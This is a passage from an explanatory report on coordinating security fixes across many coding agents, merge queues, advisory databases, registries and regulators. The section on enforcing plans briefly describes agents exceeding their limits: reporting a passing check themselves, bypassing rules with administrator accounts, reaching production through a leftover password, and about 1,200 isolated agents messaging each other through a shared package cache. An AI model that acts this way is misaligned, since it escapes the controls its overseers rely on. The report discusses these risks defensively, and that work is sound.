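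An approver who sees both changes on one page may still miss the clash. Each entry should state what the change needs from other services and what it takes away from them. "Needs the audience field from the gateway" and "removes every field except these three" are much easier to compare than two sets of code. An agent can compare the entries and point out the conflict, and a test can confirm it.

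The services stay vulnerable while they wait for approval. At an attack rate of 1.9% a day, an hour's wait would add about 0.2 expected break-ins across 240 unpatched services. That added risk is small if the approver is on call, but an overnight wait would add several times as many expected break-ins.

### How does Google split one change into many?

Google has long used a similar process for changes to thousands of files, which Wright describes in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*. An engineer writes a short document that explains the change and estimates how many pieces it will need. The owners of the affected interface comment on the document, and about a dozen experienced engineers oversee the approval.

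A tool called Rosie then splits the change along the boundaries between projects. It tests each piece, sends it to a reviewer and submits it separately, so every piece has to work whether or not the others have gone in. Rosie also limits how many pieces of one change can be outstanding, and adds another reviewer if the first doesn't respond. Google submits thousands of changes a day this way.

Google now sends many changes to one "global approver", who knows what the pieces should look like, instead of asking each project's owners to review their piece. Wright explains that owners had come to trust the infrastructure teams so much that they often gave these changes only a cursory look. A program approves the pieces that match the expected pattern and leaves the unusual ones for the approver to read.

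The loginlib upgrades would suit this method. A normal upgrade changes the version in the lock file and adds an audience field to the sample tokens. If 231 pull requests do only that and nine also edit other code or delete a test, one person can review those nine carefully. Without such a tool, 240 people would each read one pull request and have nothing to compare it with.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a public version of the process. Its *Chrome Large Scale Changes* requires an approved plan for any change that splits into 30 or more pieces. The person making it can be allowed to bypass the owners' approval across the codebase until the change is finished. Someone else must still review every piece, with spot checks for correctness. A company could similarly give its agents permissions for one advisory only and revoke them when the response ends.

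Most of Google's large-scale changes have almost no effect on how programs behave, whereas a security upgrade is meant to change behaviour. A program that matches patterns can confirm that 231 pull requests are alike, but not that the change they share is right. Approval can also be slow. Chromium tells engineers to expect a first response within two days, or between a few hours and one business day for low-risk changes on the fast track. That could be too slow for a flaw like React2Shell, so a security response needs a quicker approver.

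Project owners at Google can question a change and appeal to the committee, but they can't veto it. That seems right for security fixes too, as long as teams can adjust the timing based on local knowledge. If the billing team is sending out monthly invoices, it should be able to postpone its upgrade by a few hours and record the reason.

### How does a merge queue test changes together?

Once agents have permission to merge, a merge queue can test each change together with others about to enter the same branch. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains the steps. In the earlier clash over the shop's prices, pull request 1 stores prices in pence, and pull request 2 gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more.

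1. Pull request 1 joins the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch with the main branch plus pull request 1, and its tests pass.
2. Pull request 2 joins. GitHub creates another temporary branch with the main branch plus both pull requests.
3. The test for a £20 order fails on the combined code, because the program now reads 2,000 pence as more than 50.
4. GitHub removes pull request 2 from the queue and merges pull request 1.

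If pull request 1 had failed instead, GitHub would have removed it and tested pull request 2 again without it. An urgent fix can jump to the front of the queue, but every pull request already being tested then has to start again. One setting also lets a pull request with failing checks merge as part of a group, provided the last one in the group passes. This helps when tests are unreliable, but it can also hide a real failure in one of the pull requests.

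Uber built its own queue, SubmitQueue, after changes that had each passed their tests caused problems when combined. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) describes how hundreds of such changes entered the code for Uber's passenger app within minutes, shortly before a launch. Together they made the app much slower, and engineers needed several hours to find the ones responsible. In one week before SubmitQueue was introduced, the main branch for Uber's iPhone apps passed all its checks only 52% of the time.

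The researchers also found that a change that passed alone could fail when combined with others that touched the same part of the code. The chance of this was 5% with two such changes pending and 40% with 16.

Testing the changes strictly one after another would prevent these failures but take too long. At 30 minutes each, the last of a thousand changes would wait more than 20 days. SubmitQueue therefore starts testing later changes before it knows whether the earlier ones will pass. For three changes, there are seven possible test runs:

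- change 1 alone
- change 2, with or without change 1
- change 3, with neither of the others, either one or both

Only three of the seven runs will turn out to matter. If change 1 passes, for example, the run of change 2 without it is wasted. SubmitQueue predicts which runs it will need from details such as the size of the change and the results of earlier tests. Suppose each change has a 95% chance of passing alone, and change 2 has a 5% chance of clashing with change 1. The run with all three changes is needed only if change 1 passes and change 2 then passes with it:

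0.95 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.855

If SubmitQueue starts by testing change 1, changes 1 and 2 together, and all three changes together, those are the right three runs 85.5% of the time. It also works out which parts of the program each change affects and tests unrelated changes separately.

Uber has since added a way for small changes to overtake large ones. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CI at Scale*, explain that SubmitQueue tests the small change both with and without the large one. If the results agree, the order doesn't matter and the small change can go first. A one-line security upgrade could use this to get past a slow rewrite without restarting everyone else's tests. Running every test that might let a change overtake uses a lot of computing resources, so Uber later made SubmitQueue predict how long each run will take and start only the runs it is most likely to need. Those later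 improvements cut the resources used for testing by about 53%.

### Why would a merge queue miss the login outage?

A GitHub merge queue covers a branch of one repository. In the 240-service example, each of the 241 repositories would have had its own queue with one relevant pull request in it. Each pull request would have passed its tests against the latest code in its own repository and been merged. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, notes that GitHub's merge queues and GitLab's equivalent, merge trains, are both limited to a single repository.

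Zuul, an open-source system used by the cloud-computing project OpenStack, can queue changes from several repositories together. According to OpenStack's *Project Gating*, when repositories share a queue, the tests for each change automatically include the changes ahead of it. A developer can also declare that one change depends on another in a different repository. OpenStack says that if the change it depends on fails its tests, Zuul removes both from the queue.

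Even a shared queue would have missed the login outage without a better test. The services' tests never involved the gateway, so they would have passed with or without the filter. Somebody has to write a test that sends a real login through the gateway:

```python
def test_billing_login():
    start(gateway=proposed_gateway, billing=proposed_billing)

    billing_token = login_provider.issue(audience="billing")
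    assert gateway.request("/billing", billing_token).accepted

    forum_token = login_provider.issue(audience="forum")
    assert gateway.request("/billing", forum_token).refused
```

The first `assert` fails when the filter and loginlib 3.4.2 are both in place, because the gateway removes the audience field. The second fails with loginlib 3.4.1, because the security hole is still open. The tokens must come from the login provider or a faithful copy of it, because an agent that wrote them by hand could make the same wrong assumption in the test as in the code.

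The changes also go live at different times, so the test has to cover the intermediate states as well as the final one. Five changes that can each be on or off have 32 possible combinations. If the plan fixes their order, only six occur: none of the changes, the first one, the first two, and so on. Engineers can test all six, and undoing the changes in reverse order creates no new combinations. In the login plan, upgrading each group of services would count as one change, because the 12 services upgrade before the other 228.

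Keeping a test copy of the gateway and 240 services running costs money, and a test that starts many programs fails more often for unrelated reasons. The company could instead test the gateway with a few representative services before the rollout, then try one real login after each upgrade. A service with unusual login code might still fail, but the failure would affect only that service or its group.

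### Should the platform or the prompt enforce the plan?

The easiest way to introduce the plan is to add an instruction to every agent's prompt, such as "Do not merge a security change until the response plan allows it." But an agent may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. The company also has to keep the wording current in 241 repositories, and Dependabot doesn't read prompts.

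The platform can enforce the rule for everyone. An administrator can require a status check that passes only when the plan allows the change, and the deployment system can make the same check before it releases anything. The administrator must set the platform to accept the check's result only from the program that reads the plan, so that an agent can't report a pass itself. Agents also shouldn't use an administrator's account, which can normally bypass the rules.

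This check can easily detect a loginlib upgrade from the lock file, but the filter would be harder to detect because it looks like ordinary work on the gateway. While a response is in progress, the company could hold back all agents' changes to a short list of shared systems, such as the gateway and the customer database, unless the changes are in the plan. Unrelated work on those systems would then have to wait.

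Prompts are still useful for what a program can't easily check. An agent that has just edited the sample tokens knows that the new version needs another field, and its prompt can include an instruction to record this. If the agent forgets, the plan loses some information, but the agent still can't merge on its own.

Technical limits can also have gaps. Russo cites a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through a shared package cache. A company that blocks unapproved merges should therefore also check whether its agents can reach production another way, for example with a deployment password left in a settings file.

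### Does a central plan make one mistake worse?

The main objection to central planning is that one mistake in the plan can spread to all 240 agents. If they decided separately, some might choose a different version or notice a problem that the others missed. A fault in the planning system can also stop every response at once.

GitHub's merge queue is meant to prevent bad merges, but on 23 April 2026 a fault in it caused them. When the queue merged several pull requests as a group using one particular method, it undid earlier changes. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. According to GitHub's status page, the faulty merges happened between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC. Pull requests merged outside the queue were unaffected. No code was lost from the repositories' histories, but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub couldn't safely repair all of them automatically.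 If one of the undone changes was a security patch, the owner could have believed the repository was fixed when it wasn't.

The objection is weaker when the agents would have acted alike anyway. Nearly all of them would choose loginlib 3.4.2 because the advisory recommends it, so a plan that does the same adds little risk. The objection matters more when the agents have to rewrite code or replace a package, since independent attempts could produce a better fix. The planner can keep that benefit by asking two or three agents for separate drafts, which GitHub already allows for a single alert, and trying the best ones in the first group of services. The other services then follow the draft that worked.

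Carrying out a plan in stages limits the harm if the plan is bad, as it does with a fix. Uber does this under central control when one change affects many services. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* reports that, of 500,000 changes to one of its repositories, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. Uber sorts its services into six levels of importance and starts with the least important. A central program collects the results, and each service checks with it before upgrading. The next level can begin once enough services at the current level have succeeded. If too many fail, the system blocks the change and alerts its author.

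Central control helps protect services with poor monitoring, which might install a bad change without noticing, because a failure detected elsewhere can stop the change before it reaches them. Uber's first settings were too cautious, and a simulation predicted that services at the second-highest level would wait at least 40 hours. Engineers adjusted the settings to release every level within 24 hours, and the first few real rollouts matched the new predictions. Uber doesn't say how many bad changes the system has stopped. For an urgent security fix, 24 hours may still be too long, especially because the most important services go last.

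Stages don't help if the planning system breaks down. If agents carry on without it, they lose the protection while nobody is watching the whole response. If they stop, services stay vulnerable until somebody repairs the planning system. The safer default is probably to stop the agents and let two engineers approve urgent changes by hand, using a route that doesn't depend on that system. The company should practise this procedure in advance.

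An attacker who took over the planning system could also try to send a malicious version to every service. The system should therefore be able to block a change but not merge one. Each repository would keep its own tests and merge permissions, so a false approval in the plan would not be enough to install anything.

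## Who can slow or correct a response that spans many organisations?

A company can make its own agents follow one plan, but nobody has that authority over the online shop, the bank and the thousands of other organisations that use parselib. No reviewer or merge queue covers them all. A few bodies can still influence many of these organisations at once, because each controls something the agents depend on.

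| Body | What it can see | What it can change | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory databases | Reports of flaws and malware | The entry that bots, agents and scanners read | Changes that agents made because of an earlier entry |
| Package registries | Releases and downloads | Which versions people can install | Versions already in lock files or on servers |
| Code hosts | Alerts, pull requests and test results on their own platform | Alerts and default settings | Deployments, and many merges |
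| Suppliers of coding agents | Their own agents' work | The model, the default instructions and access to the agent | Code that customers have merged |
| Governments | What the law makes companies report | Deadlines and official advice | Patches that organisations have installed |

### What happens when an advisory is wrong?

GitHub's reviewers check a vulnerability advisory before it triggers alerts, but a program automatically publishes the malware advisories that GitHub imports from the Open Source Security Foundation, without anyone reading each one. GitHub argues that whether a package is malware is close to a yes-or-no question, and that a review queue lasting days would help an attacker who is already stealing credentials.

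To guard against bad data in this feed, GitHub limits how many advisories one import may create. An import that exceeds the limit stops, publishes nothing and alerts the staff. Each entry also records where it came from, and staff can withdraw a whole batch in one step. The limit should catch a flood of false entries, but it would miss one false entry about a package that millions of programs use.

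Databases also copy from one another, which can make one mistake look like several independent reports. GitHub found that more than half of the new npm reports in the foundation's collection each month had come from GitHub itself, so GitHub's importer discards the ones that originated there.

One false notice came from GitHub's own malware data. On 4 June 2026, GitHub flagged every version of supabase, an npm package for the database platform of the same name, as malware. It told users to treat any computer with the package as fully compromised and to replace all its passwords and keys immediately. GitHub withdrew the notice as a false positive two and a half hours later. According to the timestamps in OSV's *MAL-2026-5187* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the foundation's collection picked up the warning in about nine minutes and the withdrawal in about 26.

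Some sites take much longer to correct their copies. OSV's *MAL-2026-4390* (2026) records that a malware report about another npm package, @flowselections/core, was withdrawn on 26 May. Four weeks later, Hacktron's *@flowselections/core @1.0.9* (2026) still labelled the package malicious, although the site had retrieved its data from OSV that same day. A withdrawal doesn't prove that a package is safe, but an agent that consulted only Hacktron wouldn't have known that the report had been withdrawn.

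Official lists can repeat mistakes too. The US agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2022 it added CVE-2022-28958, a supposed flaw in a home router. Jacob Baines of VulnCheck examined the evidence and called the vulnerability fake that December, according to Vumetric's *A year on, CISA realizes debunked vuln actually a dud* (2023). The entry stayed on the list for almost another year, until CISA (2023) removed it for insufficient evidence.

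An advisory can also describe a real flaw but give the wrong fix. In *Reporting an issue with GitHub Security Advisories*, a user complained that an entry listed a fix only in version 7 of a package, although versions 5 and 6 also had fixes. Scanners were flagging fixed programs as vulnerable. A coding agent that trusted the entry could have moved a program up two major versions, and rewritten its code to match, when a patch release would have been enough.

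### Why doesn't a withdrawal reverse the changes?

Suppose the parselib users have all moved to version 2.4.3, which fixed the original flaw, and a scanner then wrongly reports 2.4.3 as malware. The advisory database publishes a notice at 10:00. The notice lists no fixed version, so thousands of agents look for the last safe release, and many choose 2.4.2. Where the owners' rules allow it, auto-merge merges the downgrade and a deployment installs it. The database withdraws the notice at 12:30.

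By then, the affected lock files contain 2.4.2 and the servers are running it, which reopens the original security hole. The withdrawal doesn't change this. The older advisory still covers 2.4.2, so Dependabot will propose 2.4.3 again. It may have done so before 12:30, while the newer advisory was prompting downgrades.

If 2.4.2 had no known flaw, no security alert would prompt anyone to return to 2.4.3. A routine version update might eventually restore 2.4.3, unless somebody had told the bot to ignore that release during the scare. A notice covering every version, like the one for supabase, would be harder to recover from. Agents might have removed parselib and rewritten the shop's forty calls to use another package, and staff might have spent the day replacing passwords.

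Reversing all these changes automatically would also be risky. Some owners will have built new work on the replacement package by the afternoon, and others may prefer it. GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository by itself in April 2026, even though its own merge queue had caused the wrong merges. Each owner therefore has to decide what to reverse, and first has to know which changes the false notice caused. A company that keeps one record for each advisory can look them up, but no such record covers separate companies. When a database withdraws an advisory, a code host could provide some of this information by sending a second alert to every repository that merged a pull request because of the advisory.

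### What can a package registry do?

When a registry removes a package by mistake, builds that depend on it can fail even if nobody reads an advisory. On 23 July 2025, npm replaced stylus, a package for styling web pages, with a placeholder carrying a notice that stylus had contained malicious code. The security company Checkmarx found none in the package. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* explains that an account connected with stylus had published a different, malicious package. The account was banned, and everything associated with it, including stylus, was marked as malware. Checkmarx couldn't tell whether a person or a program had done this.

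Developers who installed stylus directly from npm couldn't build their programs for about 12 hours. The maintainers asked for help on social media and worked with GitHub and npm to restore the package. Organisations that kept their own copies of npm packages in a private cache had a shorter outage or none. But a private cache can also keep a truly malicious package available after npm has removed it, so when npm removes a package, the cache's owner has to decide quickly whom to believe.

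Checkmarx says attackers could have offered harmful workarounds during the outage, although it knows of no confirmed victims. Coding agents could make this more dangerous, because an agent told to repair a failing build might search for a substitute, and agents in many companies could find the same one.

The placeholder stops other people from taking a removed package's name, which happened in an earlier incident. npm removed one user's packages but left their names free, and other people published new packages under eleven of them. Ten were exact copies of the old code and the eleventh contained text from the Bible, but an attacker could have used the names to spread malware. npm restored the user after 41 minutes.

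A placeholder can also remain in projects after the mistake that created it is fixed. *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* (Gooding, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a fault in npm's tools put placeholders on at least 13 packages with one-character names and made those placeholders the default versions to install. npm corrected the registry, but it can't edit developers' lock files. Those files could still contain the placeholder, so Gooding advised developers to check them.

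### What can code hosts and agent suppliers stop?

GitHub can change the behaviour of many repositories at once, as it did with the three-day cooldown on version updates, because Dependabot watches more than 30 million. It can also stop a whole category of alerts. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022) announced a pause in malware alerts about two weeks after they began.

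The pause took effect quickly, but it stopped correct warnings along with false ones for more than three years. GitHub warns that a private package with the same name as a malicious public one can still cause a false alarm. A pause limited to one advisory or package would stop far fewer correct warnings.

GitHub staff reviewed an invalid vulnerability report that the US National Vulnerability Database had rated critical, and agreed to stop sending warnings about it. According to PortSwigger's *Invalid CVE saga highlights potential problems in the automated vulnerability alert process*, GitHub had no way at the time to retract the alerts it had already sent. A code host also has little information about what happens after deployment. It can count the shops that merged parselib 2.4.3 and check their test results, but it usually can't tell whether their customers can still pay.

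The supplier of a coding agent could notice, for example, that thousands of its agents chose the same downgrade within an hour. It could then tell its agents to check that the advisory is still valid before they finish, or it could pause that kind of task. Dependabot and other suppliers' agents would carry on. A supplier can help most when its own model update caused the mistake, because it can restore the old model for every customer. But if it stops its agents altogether, companies that rely on them for security fixes have to find people to do the work.

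According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how customers will use them. Users, who know their own work, may not know about those weaknesses. This limits what suppliers can do. In the parselib case, a supplier might see an unusual number of downgrades without knowing which ones affect a hospital's booking system.

### Do official deadlines make organisations act together?

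CISA issued its current rules, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June 2026. The directive binds federal civilian agencies, and CISA (2026) presents it as a useful model for everyone else. Previously, according to Tenable, every flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities had the same deadline. The deadline now depends on public exposure, known exploitation, automated attacks and the control an attacker gains.

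Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions and must also check for signs of a break-in, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some fixes can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies must adopt the timetable by 7 December 2026.

CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for every vulnerability with a CVE number, according to its *BOD 26-04* (2026). Each federal agency then needs to answer only whether its own system is exposed. Agencies with public systems will therefore often calculate the same deadline from the same data, and an error in CISA's answers could speed up or delay all of their responses.

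Letting less urgent fixes wait spreads out the work. For the most urgent ones, the accompanying guidance leaves less time for a staged rollout than the three-day deadline does. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the guidance advises agencies to collect evidence and then apply critical patches within 2 to 24 hours of a flaw's listing. If scripts assign agents as soon as CISA adds a flaw to the list, many agencies will begin at the same time.

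The rules may spread beyond federal agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its matching rules mandatory by the same December date. Wiley Rein expects similar terms in government contracts and warns that companies may wrongly assume everybody must follow the timetable. It calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The pressure was weaker under the previous directive because CISA didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

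CISA has also slowed a shared response. On 10 May 2022, Microsoft released an update that fixed CVE-2022-26925, a Windows flaw that attackers were exploiting. On domain controllers, the servers that manage logins across a Windows network, the update could stop people and services from signing in. After a warning from Microsoft, CISA (2022) temporarily took the flaw off the list on 13 May. CISA (2022) put it back on 1 July, explaining that the original fix would have broken certificate logins at many agencies. It set a new deadline of 22 July and added instructions for installing Microsoft's June updates without an outage, according to The Record's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Windows bug*.

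This is the closest real case to a government preventing the login outage in the 240-service example. It worked because Microsoft could see the failures and knew whom to tell. But the correction meant that for seven weeks the agencies had no deadline for fixing an exploited flaw. It also did not help any agency that had already installed the update and lost its logins.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents that affect their products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets a limit of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification, both counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix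 or other corrective measure becomes available.

None of these deadlines requires anyone to install a patch. The online shop uses parselib but doesn't sell it, so it probably has nothing to report. Most of the Act's other duties apply only from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The duty to report also lasts longer than the duty to deal with vulnerabilities, continuing after the manufacturer stops supporting a product (Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*).

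The reports go to a national response team and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. They don't go straight to the public, so they shouldn't trigger coding agents directly. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries, though in exceptional cases it delays doing so. These teams may learn before any single company that attackers are exploiting the same package in many companies' products. But they may not learn that a fix is breaking logins across those companies, since an outage caused by a sound security patch might not count as a severe security incident.

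### Should regulators limit correlated responses?

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should treat correlated behaviour by agents as a new risk to whole systems. In finance, their main example, firms whose agents use similar models and overlapping data may choose the same strategy without consulting each other and move a market very quickly. They expect similar problems when agents decide how to share personal data or which online content to remove. Their argument also applies to security updates, which they don't discuss.

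Programmers in the 1986 experiment often failed on the same inputs without planning to, so the claim that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional is too strong. The newer concern is how fast agents act and how many organisations might share one supplier. A regulator could reasonably act on that concern without assuming that people behave independently.

Financial regulation offers two starting points. The EU already regulates some technology suppliers as critical to banks, and Reed and colleagues expect the UK to designate major AI providers in a similar way by the end of 2026. A committee of the UK Parliament has also recommended stress tests for AI in finance by the same date. Coding agents could be tested in a comparable way by sending a harmless practice advisory that contains a deliberate mistake to test repositories at many companies. This would measure how similar the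 agents' responses are before a real advisory contains a mistake.

The EU's AI Act requires users of "high-risk" systems to suspend them when they have reason to think a risk has arisen. An agent that updates a shop's software packages probably falls outside that category. Even if it were high-risk, the duty would fall on each company separately, and each would have to recognise its own problem first.

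A stronger limit would let a code host hold back a security fix from most of its customers while a small group tries it. Suppose 10,000 repositories need parselib 2.4.3, there is a 2% chance that it breaks every repository that installs it, and attackers compromise 1% of unpatched repositories a day. If every repository installs it at once, the expected number of broken repositories is 200. If 100 install it first and the rest wait six hours, that number falls to 2, but attackers compromise about 25 of those waiting. The hold does much less harm overall, provided somebody notices the fault and reports it in time.

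Those 25 owners would have a serious complaint, however, because a fix existed and a company they didn't control kept it from them. An owner who installs a bad fix at least chose to install it, or chose the rule that installed it. Owners' needs also vary widely around the average. A bank under attack may need the fix within minutes, while a hobby project could wait a month. Owners should therefore be able to override the hold, although an agent with permission to override it could bring back the original problem.

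Liability might discourage platforms from offering such a hold. Reed and colleagues suggest sharing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A code host that controlled the timing would then bear more responsibility for harm during the delay. They also point out that careful monitoring can create evidence against the organisation that does it, which gives organisations a reason not to monitor. Lawmakers could protect a platform that imposes a short, reasonable delay, but too much protection would leave it little reason to get the decision right. Microsoft funds the research project that produced the paper and also owns GitHub, so it has an interest in how that responsibility is assigned.

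A central power to stop fixes would also attract attackers. Someone exploiting the old parselib could report the repaired version as malware, hoping the platform would hold it back. This is a realistic risk because malware advisories are imported automatically, and GitHub deliberately publishes them before anyone has read them. For a release that fixes a known vulnerability, it would be safer to have a person check the malware report within minutes and to let any hold expire unless someone renews it.

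A platform could instead publish its data on reverts and leave the decision to the owners. If 3% of the repositories that installed parselib 2.4.3 had reverted it within an hour, a company could pause its own rollout until that figure fell. This would force nobody to wait, and it would give smaller companies some of the information that Uber has about its own services. But agents in thousands of companies might all stop at the same threshold, even when the reverts came from one large customer with an unusual setup. The platform would need to count organisations as well as repositories, and show how many had kept the fix without trouble.
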